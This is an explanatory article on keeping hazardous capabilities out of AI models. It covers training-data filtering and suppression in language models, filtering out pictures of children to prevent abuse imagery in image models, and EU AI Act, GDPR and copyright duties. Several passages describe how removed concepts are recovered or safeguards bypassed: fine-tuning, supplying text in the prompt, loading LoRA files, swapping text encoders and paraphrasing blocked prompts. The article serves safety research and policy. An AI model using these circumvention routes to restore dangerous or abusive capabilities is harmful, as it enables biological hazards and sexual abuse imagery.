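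Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked each one with and without the paper's abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even with the abstract, which is a good reason to use both defences. But no defence or combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the text.

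A company that hosts its own model could make use of this limitation. It could serve the same filtered model to everyone but give only trusted researchers a database of the sensitive material to search.

The researchers also added documents full of false statements about the hazardous topics, expecting the model to learn the wrong answers. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on multiple-choice questions.

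### Removing words, and training against the subject

Discarding whole documents is crude, since a history of a city may contain only one paragraph on its cholera epidemic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their strictest version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and trained the model on the rest of the document.

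Filtering medical tokens out of the training data left the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, performing on medicine like an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering out whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Token filtering was also harder to reverse than RMU, a method that redirects a trained model's internal signals for the unwanted subject. To catch up with the unfiltered model through fine-tuning, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as the model edited with RMU.

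The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. A likely reason is that medicine appears throughout ordinary writing, while the details of dangerous pathogens are in a small number of specialised papers, so a document filter can remove most of them. The two studies also used different post-training methods and model sizes. Developers have little reason to expect the tenfold advantage to hold for a broad subject.

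In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether filtering a subject out of the training data works better when the developer also trains the model against that subject. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the top fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text, to make the model worse at predicting it.

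Gradient ascent badly damaged edited image models, but here it raised the model's average error on general text only slightly. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training between ascent steps supports useful predictions, while the ascent steps work against medical ones. The program also has to keep separate running averages for the two kinds of gradient. When both kinds shared the same averages, the damage spread heavily into biology.

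The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered model, so the RMU column shows the combined effect of filtering and RMU.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression (DETER) |
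|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training gave more than twice the resistance of filtering alone or RMU at every model size. At the largest size, it gave about 20 times the resistance of filtering alone and about 14 times that of RMU. The trend matters more than any single result, because the other methods hardly gained from scale. If the trend continued, the advantage would be very large in a commercial model, but four models with at most a billion parameters are too few and too small to establish that.

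The absolute numbers are small. Two million tokens is roughly the length of 15 to 20 novels, and about 0.01% of the largest model's training data. The numbers also measure something narrower than ability, because a model can learn to predict the wording of medical abstracts before it can answer medical questions. When the fine-tuning ended, the suppressed model was still worse at answering questions than the filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet combined suppression with token filtering, which looks like the natural next experiment.

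### What filtering did for image models

The best-known attempt to filter an image model is Stable Diffusion 2, whose makers left out training images that a classifier had scored as probably explicit. The filtering partly worked. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports 376 explicit detections for version 1.4, 197 for the filtered version 2.1 and 22 for a copy of 1.4 edited with the paper's method. According to *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), version 2.1 limited explicit content when a prompt used sexual words but still drew nude women when the prompt only named an artistic style. In *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the change in nudity ranged from a 12% drop to a 16% rise, depending on the prompts.

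None of these comparisons isolates the filter's effect, because version 2 also has a different text encoder and a higher resolution. In a controlled experiment, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image model on collections with different shares of unsafe images, then tested each version on 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them adversarial. The share of outputs that were unsafe was 16.6% when the training data contained no unsafe images, 20.6% when it contained 1.2% (the share in the original collection), and 26.4% when it contained 9.6%.

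Filtering the original collection therefore removed about a fifth of the unsafe outputs. The rate of unsafe outputs depended on the share of unsafe images in the collection, not their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when the researchers mixed them with 8 million others, and 26.2% when mixed with 1 million. So a filter that catches a fixed fraction of unsafe images should help a large collection about as much as a small one.

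Friedrich and colleagues found no cost in FID, CLIP score or a measure of human preference, though such averages can miss local damage.

Images that the filter missed explain little of the remaining 16.6%. When the researchers removed every image flagged by any of four safety classifiers, the rate fell only to 13.6%. Training on real photographs instead of synthetic pictures raised the rate to 23.1%. Results for the same filtered model ranged from about 9% to 19% depending on the classifier, but it was the safest of the full-scale models by all four measures. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model was building unsafe pictures out of safe ones.

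### How a model joins two things it learned separately

A model that has seen horses and blue objects, but never a blue horse, can often draw one. This ability is called composition. Cross-attention helps explain it because "blue" and "horse" each have their own key and value, so both can shape the same part of the picture even if the two words never appeared together in training.

Image models can combine concepts they learned separately, and without this ability they could do little more than repeat their training set. The same ability lets them produce combinations that a filter has removed from the data. A model trained without any pictures of blue horses can still draw one if it has seen blue cars and brown horses. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete every picture containing blue or every picture of a horse, and such component concepts tend to be harmless and common.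 Models often fail to combine concepts correctly, but this adds little safety because a persistent user can keep trying until one attempt works.

The most serious case is sexual abuse material involving children. Leaving such material out of the training data is necessary but may not be enough, because a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content might combine them. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow this advice.

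### Testing the advice to filter out children

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether that advice works. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways for a filter to detect a child from a picture, its caption or both. In a sample from one dataset, the best found 94% of the children but also flagged 35% of the pictures without a child.

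They then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, one with 2.3 million pictures of all kinds and one with 34 million pictures containing faces. On the larger dataset their filter found only 87% of the children, because the most accurate detector was too slow and expensive to run on so many pictures. They estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger one.

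Nobody can lawfully or ethically test such a model on the real target, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless combination instead, a child wearing glasses. Like nudity, glasses change how a person looks, and the models could learn about them from pictures of adults. Human raters judged whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

The researchers measured safety by the number of tries a user needs. If each try succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-r)^n$. They looked for the smallest $n$ that makes this at least 95%:

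$$1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.9$, one try gives a 90% chance of success and two give 99%, so $n$ is 2. With $r = 0.25$, ten tries give 94.4% and eleven give 95.8%, so $n$ is 11. A filter that cut the success rate from 90% to 25% would therefore make the user try only nine more times, even though the drop would look impressive in a table of rates. The filter would have to cut the rate to 1% to raise $n$ to about 300. A hosted service might notice a person who makes 300 such requests, but it is very unlikely to notice one who makes 11.

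After filtering, users needed at most 12 tries on the smaller dataset and 9 on the larger. Twelve tries correspond to a success rate of 22% to 24% per picture. The filter also made the children in the pictures look six to eight years older than those from the unfiltered models.

Creţu and colleagues take the lower number for the larger dataset as a sign that filtering would do even less for commercial models, which train on billions of pictures. That is plausible, but the larger dataset also contains only pictures with faces, which alone could explain the difference.

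Filtering gave open-weight models almost no protection. After fine-tuning on pictures of children, the filtered model needed one more try than the unfiltered model on the smaller dataset and the same number on the larger. The researchers concluded that filtering out children gives limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to models that anyone can download.

Even a perfect filter would not have changed that. To imitate one, they tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced it, either by name or by description. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures of it, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for kitten, which could have helped the model, so they also tried a scrambled name, and the figure was 85.

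This result also provides the kind of control that was missing when Liu and Zhang retrained edited models. Stable Diffusion learned Sprigatito quickly even though the character was not in its training data. Fast relearning is therefore poor evidence that an edit left a concept in place, at least for something as simple as a cartoon animal.

The study has limits, which its authors acknowledge. A child wearing glasses is a simpler subject than the one they care about, and their pictures nearly always show a clothed person with a visible face. The real combination might be harder for a filtered model to produce, but a developer would need much better evidence of this before relying on the filter.

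### What else the filter changed

Pictures of children often also show things like mothers and playgrounds, so filtering out children leaves fewer pictures of those too. Creţu and colleagues prompted each model 50 times with a single word and had people rate the pictures. With the larger dataset, "playground" produced a recognisable playground less often after filtering, probably because most of the playgrounds in a collection of faces had children in them. Women and mothers appeared more often as paintings or in other stylised forms. With both datasets, the mothers looked older after filtering.

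Creţu and colleagues then tried filters with fewer false alarms. On the larger dataset, these filters mostly corrected the ageing of mothers and the stylised depiction of women. On the smaller one, they created new problems, with fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers than before filtering. A standard score for overall image quality changed significantly in only two cases, so it would not have revealed most of these effects.

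They also noticed, without measuring it, that more of the mothers wore head coverings after filtering. A filter that removes pictures of some groups of mothers more often than others changes which mothers the model tends to depict. Anyone who filters training data therefore needs the same demographic counts as someone who edits a finished model.

### Why the results for text may not carry over to images

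Filtering the training data left language models with a lasting deficit in hazardous biology but did little to stop image models from producing nudity. The most basic difference is that hazardous biology requires exact facts, while a nude image only has to look right. A model can't work out the missing facts from general biology, but it can learn most of what a naked body looks like from pictures of swimmers, statues and bare arms.

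A removed concept is also easier to teach back to an image model than to a language model. An attacker who wants to restore specialised biology knowledge has to find or write good material on it, while pictures of a simple visual concept are easy to find. Neither attack takes much computing, so much of the difference in difficulty comes from the supply of examples.

Harmless fine-tuning also affected the language and image models differently. The filtered language models learned nothing about hazardous biology from fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. But when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered image model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers had passed as safe, its rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The rate rose by less, between 4.4 and 6.0 points, in the models that had seen unsafe images. The filtered model's advantage over the model trained on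 the original, unfiltered collection therefore shrank from 4 points to at most about 1.3. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the model better at drawing in general, including unsafe pictures.

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction within language models. They suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, because a model doesn't need particular facts to show these tendencies. Other researchers had found that models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers.

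Image concepts differ in how much they depend on the training data. In the experiments of Friedrich and colleagues, nudity and sexual content depended on it most, while hate and self-harm hardly did. A scene is usually hateful because of its context, even if every object in it is ordinary. A particular cartoon character is closer to a fact, since combining a cat with a leaf wouldn't produce Sprigatito. For characters like that, filtering may work well against ordinary prompts, though the same experiment shows that it does little against fine-tuning.

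### Cost, timing, reversibility and precision

Filtering text takes little computation compared with training because a word search clears most of the documents. Captions can't be used to clear pictures in the same way, because the best caption-only detector in the child-filtering study found 59% of the children in one dataset and 68% in the other. A program therefore has to examine every picture. Creţu and colleagues estimate that their method would take a single graphics processor ten years on a collection of two billion pictures. That is about 88,000 GPU-hours, more than half the GPU time used to retrain Stable Diffusion 2.

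Filtering the data is the only extra work for someone who is about to train a model anyway. Someone who already has a model would also have to retrain it, which takes far more computing than an edit. *Erased but Recoverable*, for example, makes its edits on one graphics card, and generating the 200 pictures of the target used in the process takes about three minutes.

Timing often limits the developer's options before cost becomes a factor. A data filter can remove only concepts that the developer thought of before training. If an illustrator complains after release, or a studio launches a new character, the developer must either edit the model or screen its outputs. Suppression during training allows a little more time. Glarou and Jaggi found that it still worked when they started it 60% of the way through. Starting that late made the suppressed knowledge somewhat harder to restore by fine-tuning,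 but it also reduced biology performance more.

A developer may also want to reverse the removal for some users, such as a vaccine laboratory that needs the virology. This is easy after an edit, because the developer still has the original weights, but after filtering it requires a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for language models that avoids the need for a second model. The method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. When the model reads virology papers, training always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time, so that the knowledge collects in the module. Deleting the module later removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

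One training run produced five versions of the model, whereas filtering would have needed five runs. Without its modules, the model resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one and much better than one edited after training, although the test used only about half a million tokens. The method also worked much better than filtering when many sensitive documents were unlabeled. A developer could release the core model and keep the modules on its own servers.

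Both approaches are imprecise. The child filter removed 27% of the smaller dataset, but only about 7% of the dataset's pictures showed a child, so roughly three of every four removed pictures had no child in them. Token filtering is more precise than document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, it reduced models' medical ability as much as document filtering did, while harming their biology ability less.

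Editing a trained model to remove a concept mostly damages closely related concepts, while filtering the concept out of the training data damages concepts that appear in the same pictures, such as playgrounds when children are removed. Creţu and colleagues didn't compare their filtered models with edited ones, so their results don't show which kind of damage is worse.

### When to combine the approaches

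The case for combining methods is strongest for developers who are training a language model for public release and want to keep hazardous knowledge out of it. Filtering the training data makes the knowledge hard to restore, and circuit breaking defends against attacks that put the information in the prompt, which filtering does not stop. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with both defences resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one. Glarou and Jaggi likewise got a better balance between resistance and general ability when they added filtering to suppression, though they tested this only on their smallest model.

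A model can still learn to decline questions about a subject filtered out of its training data, despite the worry that it would know too little to recognise them. After refusal training, Rathi and Radford's strictest token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and kept answering ordinary ones. Their document-filtered model declined ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. A developer who plans to add refusals therefore has another reason to filter by token.

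For a new image model, filtering is worth doing but isn't enough on its own. In tests by Friedrich and colleagues, filtering alone reduced unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%, and combining it with a text encoder that other researchers had adjusted for safety reduced them to 9.6%. The developer has to choose the encoder before training starts, because the image network learns to work with that encoder and can't easily switch to another.

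An edit could complement filtering by targeting a combination of concepts. The developer can redirect the phrase "blue horse" and list "blue" and "horse" among the phrases to preserve, while a filter would have to remove one of those concepts. The edit would still have the usual gaps, such as descriptions that avoid the phrase. Friedrich and colleagues didn't try an edit on their filtered models, so a developer who combines the two methods has to measure the benefit both before and after some harmless fine-tuning.

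For the developer who found unrequested nudity in a finished model, retraining on filtered data would be expensive and would only partly fix the problem. It makes more sense to edit the current model and filter the training data for the next one.

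## Whether removal satisfies legal and ethical duties

A developer who offers the edited model in the European Union must also comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate content without consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026), Alexandersson points out that the EU now regulates the technology's ability to create such content, as well as its distribution. Concept removal is meant to take away that ability, so the ban is a good test of how far removal can satisfy the law.

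### What the ban covers

The ban comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). The regulation adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices (official text on EUR-Lex). Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, including material that depicts children who are not real.

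Neither point bans every model that could produce such material. A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market or into service, can break the ban in two ways:

$$\text{prohibited} = I \;\lor\; (F \land \lnot S)$$

$I$ means that the system is intended to produce the material, as with an app sold for undressing people. $F$ means that the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. $S$ means that the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards, which reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse when someone observes or reports it.

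If an edit deleted the concept, $F$ would be false and the developer would need no further safeguards. But recovery tests bring back too many supposedly removed concepts for a developer to rely on this argument. The developer has to rely on safeguards instead, and an edit that only suppressed the concept would count towards $S$.

Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material, so someone who gets such a picture by accident does not break it.

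The maximum fine depends on the company's size. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives it as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. With turnover $T$ in millions of euros, the limits are

$$\max(35,\ 0.07\,T) \quad\text{and, for smaller firms,}\quad \min(35,\ 0.07\,T)$$

A company with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €140 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €700,000. Companies that have just outgrown the smaller category get no such relief under this ban, so one with a turnover of €100 million risks up to €35 million, more than a third of its turnover.

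The unrequested nudity in the opening case falls outside point (ba) as long as the people pictured don't exist. The same model could still fall under point (ba) if it draws celebrities by name. Letting users upload photographs widens the legal exposure much further, because the model can then produce fakes of people whose faces it never learned.

### The test for safeguards

The fullest explanation of "reasonable and adequate" is in recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the legislature's reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces these paragraphs and notes that they aren't binding on their own, though courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. Recital 12 lists data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls, filters on prompts and content, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and channels for reporting misuse.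 It doesn't mention concept removal, but it presents these as measures that safeguards "could include", so a developer can rely on other measures.

The measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they both align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The second condition covers foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass the safeguards "without significant technical modification". The recital doesn't quantify "sufficiently" or define "significant".

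The Commission has drafted guidelines on the new prohibitions as an addendum to its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the consultation on the draft opened on 2 December and closes on 8 January 2027. The draft may change before the Commission adopts it, and even the final guidelines won't bind a court. For now, developers have to justify a release mainly from the regulation and its recitals. When the final guidelines are published, they should first check how those two undefined terms are treated.

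### Applying the test to a hosted model

Suppose the developer runs an image service that accepts prompts and photographs, and has removed nudity from the model with UCE, the closed-form edit.

A general image service doesn't break the ban in the first way, because its purpose isn't to undress people. That could change if the company advertised it for making sexual pictures of real people.

The outcome is foreseeable, since users of image-editing tools constantly ask for it. Whether it is reproducible depends on how often an attempt succeeds. If one attempt in ten gets past the safeguards, a user has a 95% chance of at least one success within 29 attempts. It would be hard to argue that such an outcome isn't reproducible, even though 90% of attempts fail.

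Whether a hosted service meets its duties therefore depends on its safeguards, and editing the model is unlikely to be enough alone. Other hosted services set the standard. OpenAI and Google, for example, block prompts that ask for a person naked or in a sexual act, although people can get round these blocks (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). A service that edited its model but didn't check prompts or finished pictures would fall short of what its competitors do.

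Combining the edit with filters is more convincing, provided the developer measures the whole service. In an invented example, the edit lets 10% of hostile attempts through and an output filter misses 5% of explicit pictures. If the two safeguards fail independently, 0.5% of attempts succeed. The true figure would be higher if the explicit pictures the edited model still produces are harder for the filter to recognise, which could happen because they may be distorted or unusual.

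The developer also has to correct misuse once it is discovered, and a quick edit is useful for this. If users find a phrase that brings nudity back, the developer can add it to the UCE list and recalculate the weights in under a minute, though repeating the tests for damage takes longer. Recital 12 suggests that providers who keep control of a system through a platform or web interface could also monitor and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

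Finally, the word "demonstrably" means that the developer needs records. Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them and preserve documents. National authorities supervise most other systems; in Germany, Köver reports, the Federal Network Agency does this. In either case the developer should be able to produce the results for the unedited model, the number of attempts in each test, and the failures.

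Gathering that evidence can itself raise legal problems. To test for point (ba), the developer can use invented faces, as AI Forensics did, or photographs of adults who have agreed to the test. Point (bb) is harder to test lawfully. Recital 13 allows compliance testing where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) describes as limited, covering certain criminal investigations and authorised testing. A developer without clear authority under national law should use only harmless stand-ins, such as the child wearing glasses.

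A hosted service that combines an edit with filters, monitoring and documented tests has a good case that its safeguards are adequate. But that case rests mostly on the filters and monitoring, and it would be nearly as strong without the edit.

### Applying the test to an open-weight model

A developer might publish the edited model. The AI Act exempts open-source systems from some rules but, Alexandersson notes, not from the prohibitions in Article 5. It is unclear whether publishing weights alone counts as placing an "AI system" on the market. Alexandersson first acknowledges this, then states flatly that sharing weights fine-tuned for undressing people is illegal. The second claim is easier to defend because such weights have a forbidden purpose. For a general model the doubt remains, but recital 12 mentions open-source releases when discussing corrective measures, which suggests that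 the legislature expected the ban to reach at least some of them. Anyone who publishes weights together with working code and a demonstration page should assume that the ban applies.

Most of the safeguards in recital 12 are of little use here because users can switch off any filter that runs on their own computers. The developer must rely mainly on measures that change the weights, such as data filtering, refusal training and concept removal. Concept removal therefore matters far more than it did for the hosted service, but it is also much easier to reverse.

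How much easier depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". The regulation doesn't define the phrase, so the last column of the table is only an interpretation based on its ordinary meaning.

| What the user does | On a hosted service | On open weights | Significant technical modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the concept without naming it | Possible | Possible | No |
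| Loads a word vector or LoRA file that someone else made | Rarely possible | Possible | Doubtful, since the user only adds a file |
| Replaces an edited text encoder with the original | Not possible | Possible | Doubtful, if the original is freely available |
| Fine-tunes the model for a few minutes | Only if the service offers it | Possible | Arguable either way |
| Trains the model for days on a large new collection | Not possible | Possible | Yes |

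Many edits have trouble with the first row, because descriptions bring back a good share of what the edits removed. An edit that fails there fails without any modification. The next two rows concern circumvention that takes some skill to invent but almost none to repeat, so a court that looked at the effort of the person making the picture would probably not consider it significant.

Short fine-tuning is the hardest case to judge. It changes the model's weights, so it is a technical modification in any normal sense. But a few minutes of it can bring removed objects back, and an authority might reasonably doubt that so little work is "significant". If it counts as insignificant, hardly any edit now available would meet the requirement.

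A developer might use the best removal method that exists for the model and still find that users can easily bring the concept back. The measure would then meet one condition for adequacy, matching the state of the art, but fail the other, sufficiently reducing the outcome. A strict reading of recital 12 would rule out releasing the model, because both conditions have to hold. A more lenient reading would accept the best available method, because the recital says measures should be reasonable for the specific system. The recital also makes allowance for open-source releases, but only when it deals with correcting misuse afterwards. This allowance is realistic, because a developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting platforms to withdraw the old one, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

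Köver writes that anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model is liable for the modified model as a new system. If the safeguards were trivial to remove, the original developer may also be liable for releasing the model without adequate protection.

A quick edit to the cross-attention layers is therefore a weak defence for the publisher of an open-weight model. The publisher would have a better one if it had filtered the training data, used a removal method that has withstood independent recovery tests, and published results from fine-tuning the model before release. Even that may not be enough, depending on how authorities interpret "significant".

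### How much to demand of open developers

This uncertainty is the subject of a political dispute. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, warns against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. It believes this would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large corporations that already dominate it. A university group that releases a model can't add filters or pay lawyers as easily as a company with its own servers can, even if the group's model is no more dangerous.

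In *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, AlgorithmWatch calls for a ban on AI that people can use to create sexual deepfakes, and it counts general-purpose software such as face-swapping apps among the tools responsible. But it objects to unlimited liability for what strangers do with a published model.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues for stricter duties because EU rules act only after the harm and depend on victims to find and report the material. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The strongest EU rules also apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. The researchers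 want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

That figure uses "associated with" broadly. The researchers found manipulated sexual pictures online of eight members, all women, or about one in 35 women members. Another 22 members appeared on pages that placed links to AI generation tools beside their biography or portrait. The finding is still serious, and because those pages direct visitors to tools, it supports the argument for acting before anyone makes the pictures. It doesn't show how many of the pictures came from open-weight models.

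Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*, written before the final text, gives another reason to regulate the tools. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, can cover an image generator built into a social network, such as Grok on X, but not a stand-alone undressing app, which the AI Act can cover.

Alexandersson objects that, under strict enforcement, companies will block too much because they fear the fines, and users may turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. The second objection is plausible, because many unprotected models are already online. But it bears more on how much the ban can achieve than on what a known developer should do before releasing a new and more capable model.

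The phrase "significant technical modification" settles part of the dispute. It frees developers from responsibility for someone who spends a week retraining their model, which addresses the most serious version of AlgorithmWatch's concern. It also gives authorities grounds to act against a model that anyone can unlock with a downloaded file. Brief, low-compute fine-tuning is still in dispute, and a fixed test for it would help both sides. If the guidelines specified how much computing time and how many example pictures a safeguard has to withstand, a small research group would know what to test and victims' advocates would know what protection to expect.

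### Why suppressing outputs doesn't erase data

The EU ban applies to what a system can produce. Data-protection and copyright law can also impose duties about the training data and the model itself, and removing a concept from a trained model does less to meet those duties.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that removing information from a model's parameters and suppressing it in the model's outputs are separate goals, and that achieving either one doesn't achieve the other. Developers often treat them as the same goal.

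A model retrained without certain data may still produce the unwanted content, as the Spiderman example showed, and a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. Conversely, an output filter can block every picture of a person without changing the model's parameters, and an edit may only suppress what the model learned. The table applies this distinction between removing data and suppressing outputs to someone whose photographs are in the training data.

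| What the developer does | Photographs gone from the training set? | Influence gone from the model? | Person gone from the outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters finished pictures | No | No | Mostly, while the filter is on |
| Edits the model to redirect the person's name | No | Not shown | Mostly, under ordinary prompts |
| Deletes the photographs but keeps the model | Yes | No | No |
| Retrains without the photographs | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |

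#### Erasure requests

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data. Suppose a woman learns that a developer's training set contains her holiday photographs and asks the developer to erase them. If the right applies, the developer has to delete the stored copies, and no change to the model can substitute for that.

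Whether the duty to erase a person's data extends to a trained model depends on whether the model itself contains that data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised deciding this case by case. It said a model should be treated as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

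That standard makes recovery tests relevant to data protection. If a tester can use a learned word vector to get the woman's likeness out of an edited model, the developer can hardly call the likelihood of extraction insignificant, even if prompting with her name now produces images of someone else. The tester can check that the test didn't supply the likeness by repeating it with someone whose photographs the model has never seen.

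The edit can also require the developer to keep some of the data. UCE needs the woman's name, and methods that learn from examples need pictures of her. The developer must then justify keeping this personal data and protect it, and a published list of removed names would reveal who had complained. If the model can barely reproduce her likeness, deleting the photographs and leaving them out of the next training run may protect her better than an edit.

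#### Copyright

Copyright can raise three questions: whether the developer was allowed to copy the works for training, whether the trained model contains copies of them, and whether a particular output copies a protected work. Concept removal directly addresses only the last. It can make the model less likely to produce infringing pictures, but it doesn't make earlier copying lawful.

Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model itself contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the Stable Diffusion model was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store those works. A week later, a regional court in Munich held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that a language model contained reproductions of song lyrics it had memorised. Both were first-instance rulings, and they concerned different kinds of model and different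 national laws. Under the London court's reasoning, an edit that reliably stopped infringing outputs would resolve most of the copyright issues that remain after training, but under the Munich court's, a model that still held a suppressed work could infringe even if no user ever saw the work.

The most common tests in the field are also poor measures of copyright compliance. Copyright generally protects particular works and characters but not an artist's style, and the paintings of Van Gogh, the usual target for style removal, are out of copyright because he died in 1890. Removing a living illustrator's style may be a reasonable response to a complaint, but it often goes further than copyright requires. It can also do too little, because a model that no longer responds to the illustrator's name may still reproduce one of the copyrighted drawings when a prompt describes it. A developer who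 wants to reduce copyright risk should therefore test for close copies of specific works as well as for the style.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias

The same regulation that created the ban also made it easier to look for demographic bias. EU data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to providers and deployers of other systems and models (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The reason, given in Recital 9, is that harmful biases can also come from these systems and from how organisations use them.

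The permission applies only when processing is strictly necessary and, for models outside the high-risk category, only when the bias is likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The developer also has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must keep the data under strong security, control access and re-use, and justify the processing in writing. It can't pass the data to anyone else, and has to delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

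Developers may not need Article 4a for much of their work on image models. Gender and age aren't special categories of personal data, so balancing male and female CEOs doesn't involve such data. Counting the apparent ethnicity of generated people usually doesn't either, because those people aren't real. A developer who can measure the skew from generated pictures will also struggle to show that real people's ethnic data are strictly necessary.

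Article 4a is useful when a developer has to check a classifier against people's own descriptions of their ethnicity, or wants to find out which groups are missing from the training photographs. Even then, the bias may not meet the harm threshold. A slide show in which every CEO is white depicts people unfairly, but it threatens fundamental rights less clearly than the same skew in a tool that designs job advertisements.

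Later fine-tuning may shift the balance that a bias correction achieved, but by then the developer may have had to delete the data needed to check it, and would have to justify collecting them again. Releasing the model's weights could also transmit data that Article 4a forbids anyone to share, if the developer trained the correction on real photographs and the model memorised some of them. Generated test pictures avoid both problems.

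Article 4a gives developers a lawful way to use sensitive data to look for bias and correct it. It doesn't require anyone to do either, and it leaves developers to decide which distribution is fair.

### Who defines the concept

In October 2026, the Guardian reported a test in which AI assistants removed a hijab from a picture but refused to remove a dress. The assistants' safeguards evidently treated removing the hijab as an ordinary change of clothes and removing the dress as a matter of sexual privacy. Many women who wear a hijab would disagree, because they have chosen not to show their hair to strangers, and a realistic picture of them without the hijab overrides that choice.

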